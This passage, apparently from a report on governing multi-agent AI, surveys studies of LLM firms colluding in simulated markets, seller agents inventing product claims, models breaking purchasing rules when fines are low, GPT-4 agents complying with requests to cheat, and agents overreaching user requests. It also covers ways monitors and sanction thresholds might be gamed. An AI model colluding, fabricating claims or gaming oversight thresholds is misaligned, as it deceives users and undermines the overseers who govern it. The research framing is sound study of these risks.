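| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Permitted acts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

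Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are correct, so an overseer who punished every flagged act would punish about five innocent acts for each violation. Reviewing the alarms by hand at ten minutes each would take 98 hours. A second detector with the same error rates could narrow the alarms down to about 115, of which 90 would be correct, but only if its errors were independent of the first detector's. A copy of the same model might repeat many of the same errors.

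False alarms weaken deterrence too. If participants who comply suffer the sanction with probability q, violating the norm raises their expected sanction by only (p − q)S. With g = 100, p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the sanction must exceed 667 instead of 500. At that level, honest participants lose 33 on average for each permitted act, which may drive them away.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied this problem in a simulated marketplace where language models wrote the sellers' product listings. The platform could not check claims such as "organic" and saw only complaints, some of which came from satisfied buyers by mistake. If the platform simply lowers ratings in proportion to complaints, an honest seller's rating settles at about

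1 − c × f/ρ,

on a scale from 0 to 1. Here c is the strength of the penalty, f is the rate of mistaken complaints, and ρ is the share of lost rating that a seller regains each round. With c = 1, f = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, an honest seller ends up with a rating of 0.5, or two and a half stars out of five.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore complaints up to a rate slightly above what honest sellers receive. The platform can estimate the honest sellers' rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. The penalty for further complaints increases with the seller's rating, because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully. How much it should increase is uncertain, because the researchers assumed, but did not measure, that a misled buyer is roughly 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest rating as about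 one with the highest.

### The Cournot market experiment

In *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (January 2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested whether sanctions can stop language models from colluding. They used a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, could both make the same two products, up to 100 units a round in all. The firms could not communicate, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm making mainly one product and leaving the other to its rival.

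The researchers ran the market under three regimes:

1. With no governance, the prompt told each firm to maximise its long-run profit.
2. With a written prohibition, the prompt also banned collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. It warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but no penalty followed.
3. With sanctions, a program checked production figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it suspended the firm from the market. Firms could regain good standing by competing again, and every round they received a notice of both firms' status.

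Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairs of models drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairs used identical models and three used different ones.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by comparing each run with a competitive benchmark. One of their measures was concentration, the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 when two firms split sales equally and 1 when one firm has them all. For example, a run counted as severe if concentration was more than 80% above the benchmark. With a benchmark of 0.5, that would mean one firm had more than about 95% of sales.

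| Regime | Mean grade | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Sanctions | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions reduced severe collusion from 45 runs to 5 and lowered the mean grade for all six pairs. The written prohibition made no reliable difference. It lowered the mean grade for two Grok-4 Fast firms from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.93 to 3.60.

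The threat of sanctions was rarely enough by itself. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It blocked another 244 suspensions because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from correcting firms that had already begun to divide the market.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices also included advice to diversify production and the number of clean rounds needed to recover, feedback that the written prohibition lacked. The researchers tried several sanction schedules and chose the best one before the main runs, whereas they used a single fixed text for the prohibition. They were testing their own framework, and they scored its success partly by the same measures that triggered the sanctions. Firms that learned to keep those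 measures low could still have been colluding in some other way.

The markets were also simulated and had only two firms, with no newcomers and no contracts. More firms would make it harder to divide a market tacitly, but would also give the program more behaviour to watch. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that participants may learn to exploit the program's fixed thresholds.

Garra's experiment helps distinguish the effect of penalties from that of advice. Two firms running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. The score below is 0 for the competitive price and 1 for the monopoly price.

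| Intervention | Average score | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages for overcharging | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

Garra deducted the damages from the profits shown to the agents and did not tell them why. A search of their written plans found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator, so advice cannot explain the result. But the agents lost a little profit in every round in which they overcharged, which is easier to learn from than a rare, large fine. The experiment also used only one model and seven runs per condition. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), a review, describes a similar pattern in Q-learning programs, whose collusion in a simulated platform market fell sharply as the penalty rose.

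In Garra's market, adding a third seller that chose prices at random around the competitive level worked even better than damages. The other two firms then charged less than the new competitive price in every run. Regulators who can make it easier for competitors to enter may therefore need sanctions less.

### Violations that nobody can check

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, simulated a group that made decisions from its members' reports. Some members could gain by reporting an option that suited them instead of what they had observed. Auditing 10% of reports raised the share of correct decisions from 26.5% to 53.5%. Giving members better information without audits helped less, and the share of correct decisions was 13.5 percentage points lower than with audits.

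Audits improved accuracy only when auditors could tell whether a report was false; otherwise, none of the four levels of sanction helped. This follows from the deterrence condition, because pS is zero for any S when p is zero. The simulated members were designed to respond to incentives, so the result illustrates the logic but is weak evidence about how real agents behave.

The people who write a norm can often make violations easier to check. A clinic cannot punish an agent for exaggerating a patient's urgency if it has only the agent's word. If the agent must attach a nurse's assessment, the clinic can compare the agent's claim with it. Price collusion is harder to check because it may leave no messages between the firms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that marketplaces monitor agents' written reasoning, look for matching price rises, and suspend the agents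 involved. Matching price rises can cause false alarms, since every shop would also charge more for kettles if the wholesale price rose.

Han also asked when a stronger model makes an institution unnecessary. In one test, the answer to a puzzle depended on 16 clues held by different agents. Models with 8 billion parameters, working under rules that pooled all the clues and checked each report, were right 58 percentage points more often than a 70-billion-parameter model without those rules. The larger model was better at reasoning but did not receive all the clues.

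In three other tests, the models had everything they needed to do the institution's work themselves, such as identifying which of several records was the latest. The rules still helped DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal, but they helped Gemini 2.5 Pro less and Claude Sonnet 4.6 not at all. Rules that merely organise information may therefore become unnecessary as models improve. The same is not true of audits, because better reasoning cannot recover evidence that nobody recorded, and a more capable agent may gain just as much from a false report.

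### Whom a sanction reaches

If a marketplace bans an agent for making false claims, the agent's operator can start an identical copy under another name and loses only the old ratings. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) attributes this to a lack of "identity friction", the difficulty people have in becoming someone else. It compares the practice to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its liabilities and reopens under a new name. Törnberg concludes that accountability must rest on identifiable people or organisations, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it used.

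*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each of an agent's acts to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which divides agents into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can sanction the agents themselves.

An example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates the second task. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one will deter neither, and Anna may even confess to what Betty did. Copies of an agent that pursue the same goal resemble the twins in the second case, because suspending one copy leaves the others free to keep pursuing it.

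Records that lead to a common principal make this kind of evasion much harder. Suppose an operator runs 20 copies of an agent, each of which gains 100 from one violation, and that overseers independently detect each violation with probability 0.05. If they can sanction only the copies they catch, each sanction must exceed 2,000. If detecting one copy lets them trace and sanction all 20, the chance of catching the whole group is

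1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Each sanction then needs to exceed only 100/0.64, or about 156. This assumes that the records are complete and that the operator did not register the copies under 20 different people's names.

Requiring operators to put up something they cannot abandon can also make sanctions effective. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests registered capital or insurance to cover damage an agent may cause. In the earlier example, where p was 0.05 and an identity was worth 300, a deposit of more than 1,700 would raise the possible loss above the required 2,000. It would also keep out honest operators who could not afford it.

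Arbel and colleagues doubt that reaching the principal is always enough. Principals may be abroad, dead, insolvent or impossible to find, and even careful ones cannot watch every decision an agent makes. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that people own but AI agents run. It would hold the money and computing power the agents need, and its acts would be valid only with a digital certificate. If a court took some of the company's assets, the agents would have fewer resources for pursuing their goals. The proposal assumes that agents will protect those resources and cannot easily replace them. An A-corp would still have an identifiable owner, so it would supplement records of principals.

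*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says such records should establish which agent acted, for whom and with what authorisation. Agents would carry credentials that cover only certain actions, expire and cannot be passed to another agent. Developers would build the system that issues the credentials, and the organisations that deploy agents would keep them up to date. Cloud providers would tie them to the intended computing environment so that a stolen credential would not work elsewhere. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that such schemes were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

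Traceability reduces privacy. A patient may not want every clinic and scheduling service to know who is behind an agent's enquiry. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese national identity system that aims to provide both. The system verifies each person once, and the person then links each of their agents to the verified identity. Sub-agents that use the same server as a parent agent inherit its link. New identities take longer to create because each requires a deliberate step, and the inherited link lets an agent delegate work without escaping responsibility for it.

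### Sanctions by other participants

Participants can also sanction one another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a hunting band that turned against Cephu, an accomplished hunter. Anyone could take part, including people of the lowest status, and the sanction ended when Cephu rejoined the band. Others could similarly limit their dealings with an agent in proportion to a verified breach, then restore them once it had made amends. Nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents would change an agent's later conduct, so the proposal also attributes the sanction's effect to a legal person behind the agent.

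Agents may be poor at choosing whom to punish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players decide how many tokens to contribute to a common fund. When people could pay to punish one another, their final contributions rose by about twelve tokens. Among language-model agents, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size. The agents tended to punish the most conspicuous contributor, regardless of earlier rounds. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no difference.

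Not all agents have this problem. In an earlier example, four Claude agents kept a group with one uncooperative member at 99.5% cooperation. A clinic should still test whether agents can identify violators before letting them punish one another. It could also let agents report violations and leave the sanction to someone who can check the evidence.

### When enforcement is needed

Some agents comply once they know what to do. In the simulated clinic, plain instructions were enough, and no agent gained by ignoring them. Han gave language models a chance to misreport for private gain, but Llama and Mistral models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. Audits could not have made these models more honest in this test, though they might behave differently under stronger pressure to win.

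In Yang and colleagues' study, seller agents could win sales from rivals by making their listings more attractive. Even when instructed to be honest, the agents invented attributes in 63% to 80% of their listings, depending on the model. They invented far less when false claims lowered their ratings and therefore their sales, but only after the researchers added a short note, whenever a rating fell, suggesting that the agent reconsider what might have caused the loss. Stating the rating rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correction. A sanction may therefore fail if the agent does not connect it with its own conduct.

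A sanction that is too small can reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as purchasing agents for a company. A regulation required them to buy from vendors with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% with Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% with Gemma 4. Five models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, still complied every time. The fine only equalled the saving from breaking the rule, so by the deterrence condition it would not have been enough even if detection had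 been certain. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, which is enough to deter if the chance of detection exceeds one third.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where fining parents for collecting their children late led more of them to come late. Parents seemed to start treating lateness as something they could pay for rather than something prohibited. For models that respond in this way, they recommend leaving the size of the penalty out of the prompt. That conflicts with publishing sanctions so that participants know what to expect, and an agent that can search the web may find the figures anyway. Increasing the sanction or the chance of detection avoids the conflict.

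The experiment also partly answers Kolt's doubt about whether fines can work on AI agents. Some agents took the fine into account even though the company would have paid it. News that another company had been fined sometimes had an even larger effect. With a neutrally worded rule and the small fine, it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. But when an employee said that the purchase was urgent, compliance fell to 9% or less with every model. Each figure is based on at most 25 trials, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

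Even if a better instruction would make an agent comply, its principal may have no reason to give one. In Garra's market, prompting the agents to experiment and reminding them that lower prices usually bring more sales kept average prices slightly below the competitive level without any penalty. A firm that profits from high prices would be unlikely to choose that prompt. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that the agreement governing the marketplace has to require controls against collusion, since successful collusion benefits both the agents and their principals.

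Sanctions can also be useful against agents that do not respond to incentives. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for a knowledge base that many agents maintain, with sanctions that escalate from warnings to activity limits, suspension and bans. Some of the agents keep no memory between sessions, so a warning may have no effect on them, and their operators are responsible for checking their status. Limits and bans can still contain the damage. A fine would not deter a booking agent that keeps reserving the same slot twice because of a fault, since the agent gains nothing from the error, but suspending it frees the slots for other patients.

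## Human overseers, users and the assignment of responsibility

Suspending a faulty booking agent helps patients only if somebody notices the fault and has the authority to act. This is usually a person with limited time, whose habits change with experience. Overseers and users are therefore adaptive participants too.

### Three kinds of human oversight

*Human Agency and Oversight* describes three kinds of human oversight, using terms from an EU expert group. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision, for example by approving each one. A human "on the loop" monitors the system while it runs and can step in. A human "in command" decides whether, when and how to use the system, taking its wider effects into account.

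A clinic receptionist who confirms each booking an agent proposes is in the loop. A supervisor who watches the bookings and can halt the agent is on the loop. The head of the clinic is in command when deciding that the agent may book check-ups but not urgent cases. Being in command takes the least time, but it requires predicting how the agent will behave, and it covers only the clinic's own agent.

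### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose a booking service runs 1,000 agents that each take 50 actions an hour, for a total of 50,000. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per action can check 120 an hour, so reviewing every action would take about 417 people working without a break. At five seconds per action, 70 people would be enough, but they would hardly have time to read each request.

Monitoring needs fewer people but allows some harm before anyone reacts. If a supervisor takes two minutes to notice a fault and stop all the agents, the agents will take about 1,667 more actions in that time.

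The service could instead check a random 1% of actions, or 500 an hour, which five reviewers can handle. If 50 of the 50,000 hourly actions are harmful, the sample will include one about every two hours. Sampling is better at finding agents that misbehave repeatedly. An agent that breaks a rule in five of its 50 hourly actions commits 200 violations in a 40-hour week, and the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. But a single disastrous action has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, and a check made afterwards may come too late.

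Under escalation, software refers only risky or uncertain actions to a person. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued for this approach. If a filter escalates 1,000 actions an hour, including 45 of the 50 harmful ones, nine reviewers can check them all. They will not see the other five, but checking a random sample of the actions that were not escalated would give some idea of how many harmful ones the filter misses.

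The service cannot assume that agents will ask for help. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system may detect high uncertainty and still carry on, especially if its designers gave it no way to hand a case over.

Even full review can miss harm that does not lie in any single action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For example, an agent may have permission to read a patient's record and to email a summary to another clinic, but not to send that clinic the patient's diagnosis. A reviewer who doesn't know what the agent has read cannot tell whether the email breaks this rule. Harm that arises between agents is even harder to see. In the shared-server experiment, a reviewer looking at one request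 at a time would have had no reason to stop any of the agents from using the larger server.

### What people approve

Reviewers also approve actions they should stop. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 96 of the 238 excessive actions they saw, or 40.3%. If the nine reviewers at the booking service approved the same share of the 45 harmful actions that reached them, they would stop only 27 of the original 50.

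Yan also tested whether people would do better by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. This let through 60.4% of the excessive actions, more than case-by-case approval or automatic review by a model. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved most of the excessive actions. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time when Yan counted the time spent setting them.

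Some of these approvals may have reflected what people wanted, since an action outside the original request can still be welcome. The participants also had no real money or files at risk. Reports of actual incidents suggest that the problem also occurs outside simulations. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the action's effect clear. One such request asked for permission to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they do not show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

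People who get many approval requests may stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. The Singapore Consensus reports that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately. It also cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but interrupt agents more often too. These users may be moving from approving each decision to monitoring, which could be a sensible use of their time.

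In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115 and found similar adjustments. Practitioners set limits beforehand, watched agents work or reviewed the results. How closely they looked depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. If an assistant learns from approvals when to ask, a tired user who approves actions without checking them can train it to stop asking about those actions.

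### Over-reliance on automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output too readily. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A nurse who accepts an agent's mistaken "routine" label makes an error of commission, while a supervisor who overlooks a missing appointment because no alarm sounded makes an error of omission.

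Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group given only correct recommendations scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

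Every group in the trial used AI, so the difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. After ten correct suggestions that established trust, the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Inexperienced readers' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

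Better presentation can reduce the bias. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks, along with a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights came from three other language models of different families. Those models may be good at spotting planted errors but would be less help with an error that all the models tend to make.

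Evidence from actual clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors do not seem to have copied its output. However, the trial included no planted errors, so it does not show how they would have responded to bad advice.

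Overseers also need a reason to disagree with the system. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received recommendations from either a fair AI system or a biased one. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the biased ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Such overseers might reject a bad recommendation that would cost their employer money, but they offer little protection to applicants when the employer benefits from treating them unfairly.

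### Delegation and dishonesty

Tsvetkova and colleagues report that people tend to act more selfishly towards machines than towards one another. People may also behave worse when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw ten die rolls in private and, for each roll, earned the number they reported in US cents. Honest reporting would earn them 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time would earn them 60.

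In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| Method of reporting | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls in person | 95% |
| Stating what the machine should report for each roll | about 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

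A second study, with 801 people, let those in the machine conditions choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid dishonesty partly because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. They can escape that feeling by turning a dial towards profit and leaving the lying to the machine, but not by telling it to report a one as a six, which they know is a lie. Even explicit rules led to more cheating than reporting in person, which the researchers had not expected.

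They then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. A further experiment used a tax task in which 35% of declared income went to the Red Cross. People wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

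The human and machine agents differed much more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that 42% of human agents and 93% of GPT-4 agents carried out requests for full cheating in the die-roll task. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The human agents often refused even though they could earn a bonus by complying. For the machines, adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions was the most effective remedy, and a general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective.

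The figures for machines come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and newer models may refuse more often. The finding about vague instructions is less likely to become outdated, because it concerns what people choose. In another of the experiments, people who could see agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Developers whose agents refuse to cheat might therefore lose some customers to developers whose agents comply.

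After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves next time, including a majority of those who had cheated. Köbis and colleagues recommend that people always have the option of doing a task themselves, and that designers avoid interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. A clinic could follow the second recommendation by having its booking agent ask whether a patient's symptoms meet each of the criteria for an urgent case, instead of offering an option to get the earliest possible appointment.

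### The responsibility gap

When a learning agent does harm, it may be unclear who deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People ordinarily hold someone responsible for a machine's conduct only if that person could foresee and control it. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, so nobody meets that condition.

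The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish pointed to a different danger, that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The EDPS quotes Elish's observation that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency, as an Air France crash showed.

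In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. The driver had neglected a duty, so prosecutors were not simply blaming someone powerless. But US accident investigators also criticised Uber for not doing enough to ensure that its drivers kept watching the road, and people predictably lose attention when they sit for hours beside a system that rarely needs help.

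Human oversight was mostly nominal in Poland's job centres, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could officially override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records, staff could have corrected mistaken debt notices. But their performance targets rewarded them for the number of notices issued, so many approved notices without proper review.

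*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that, to be effective, an overseer needs enough causal power over the system and suitable access to knowledge about it. These conditions can also help in assigning blame. An adviser whose manager forbids overrides lacks the power to prevent a mistake, and a reviewer who sees only an unexplained command lacks the knowledge to do so. The Robodebt staff had more power and knowledge than either of these, but less than the people who set the targets.

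### Liability for those who deploy or profit

One reply to Matthias is that deploying an unpredictable agent is a choice. A clinic can know that its agent will fail some patients without knowing which ones. The clinic is then responsible for taking that risk, much as the owner of a dangerous animal is responsible for keeping it.

The law can also make someone pay without proof that they were at fault. Employers commonly have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and strict liability makes people pay for harm from some dangerous activities. Suppose an agent saves a clinic $40,000 a year and causes an average of $60,000 in harm to patients. If the clinic pays only for harm that it could have foreseen in detail, it may pay almost nothing and keep the agent. If it has to pay for all the harm, it will lose $20,000 a year until it improves the agent or stops using it. Making the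 clinic pay for all the harm is consistent with Ajmeri and colleagues' rule that a principal is more accountable the more autonomous its agent is.

The delegation experiments give another reason for this approach. If owners were liable only for dishonesty they had explicitly requested, they would have an incentive to give vague instructions. Making owners liable for what the agent does removes that incentive, because an owner who turns the dial to profit is then as liable for the agent's lies as one who ordered them.

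Compensating a victim does not establish that anyone did wrong, and the victim may care about that as much as the money. The organisation that deploys an agent may have little control over it, for example if the vendor changes the software overnight. A large hospital could negotiate a contract that makes the vendor pay in such cases, but a small clinic may have to accept the vendor's terms.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when many agents cause a harm together. If forty clinics' agents crowd a patient out of an appointment, each clinic may truthfully say that the patient would have lost the slot even without its agent. The law could let the patient claim full compensation from any one of the clinics and leave them to divide the cost. This would protect the patient, but a careful clinic might end up paying for careless ones. It would also give all forty a reason to agree on common rules.

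### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a requirement for human oversight, but it does not yet apply. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It defines oversight by its purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

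- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 mostly concerns monitoring with the option to step in, and does not generally require a person to approve each decision. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum can be exempt if the law considers this requirement disproportionate. If each person misses 20% of false matches and they work independently, both will miss only 4%. But if the second person relies on the first, as agents in the sepsis teams left problems to one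 another, the figure could stay close to 20%.

In the Pakistan trial, physicians had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but its errors still lowered their scores, which suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Whether a system meets the requirement that overseers be able to override it is also hard to judge from its design alone, because managers can tell overseers not to use that ability, as they did with the Polish advisers.

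*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date of Article 14, partly because technical standards were late. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), noted that the European standard covering human oversight was still under development. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

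Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, which may not include an ordinary booking or pricing agent. Even where it applies, it concerns the oversight of each system separately. Forty clinics could each give a trained supervisor a working stop button, and none of the supervisors would be responsible for watching how the clinics' agents affect one another.

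## Who should make and change the rules

Forty clinics whose agents compete for the same appointments need common rules. The participants could make these rules themselves or leave them to the system's designers, a single coordinator or public authorities. Different parties can make different rules. For example, one body can decide how bookings work while another decides who sits on that body.

### Ostrom's three levels

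The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied shared resources, distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern everyday actions, such as when a farmer may take water from a canal. Collective-choice rules govern how people make and change the operational rules, for example by a vote at the farmers' annual meeting. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in those decisions and how the collective-choice rules can change.

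For the clinics, reserving 20 appointments a day for urgent patients is an operational rule. Letting the clinics change that number by majority vote is a collective-choice rule, and giving each clinic one vote is a constitutional rule. Deeper rules are usually harder to change, and Ostrom thought this helps people know what to expect of one another.

*Governing Governance* describes two kinds of higher-level rules that bind rule-makers. Some govern which rules they should make, as a human rights treaty does. Others determine whether they can make a rule at all. For example, a bill that parliament never votes on does not become law. A law that breaks the treaty may still be valid, just as the observatory's administrator could create a working account without permission.

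### Government by the participants

Governance, as Singh defines it, leaves the rules to the stakeholders, who know what they need and notice when their needs change. In one of Singh's examples, an ocean researcher finds that scientists and teachers use only 40% of an instrument's capacity, and starts to share it with amateur enthusiasts as well. In another, the Monterey laboratory learns that its partner has hired someone who was involved in a controversy over publishing results too early. A distant rule-maker would probably not have heard about the hire, but the two laboratories respond by amending their agreement so that neither may publish joint results alone.

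Ostrom's research provides evidence that such arrangements can last. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasises this tradition's distinction between open access, where anyone may take from a resource, and a commons, which a defined group governs. In *Beyond Markets and States*, a revised version of her Nobel lecture, Ostrom (2009) reports that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always manage resources better than users do. In experiments, merely letting participants talk to each other reduced overharvesting, although game theory predicted no effect.

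Talk is seldom enough outside the laboratory, because a farmer whose crops are dying can gain a great deal by taking water out of turn. But where farmers take turns, the next in line has a good reason to watch the current user, so monitoring takes little extra effort. Ostrom also studied communities that failed, so the findings show that self-government can work and suggest when, but do not show that it usually does.

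Participants may also make rules that benefit themselves but harm others. The two kettle shops could agree to charge $40. Forty clinics could adopt a booking rule that works well for patients who use agents but badly for those who telephone.

Power can also become concentrated. *Self-governing systems* (2025), by Pitt, Ober and a colleague, favours rule by many but takes seriously the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that a few people end up controlling even democratic organisations. It cites a study of participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. People with more education, time and contacts could come to dominate. An agent might help a busy patient follow the clinics' debates, but it might also help a well-funded group submit a thousand proposals.

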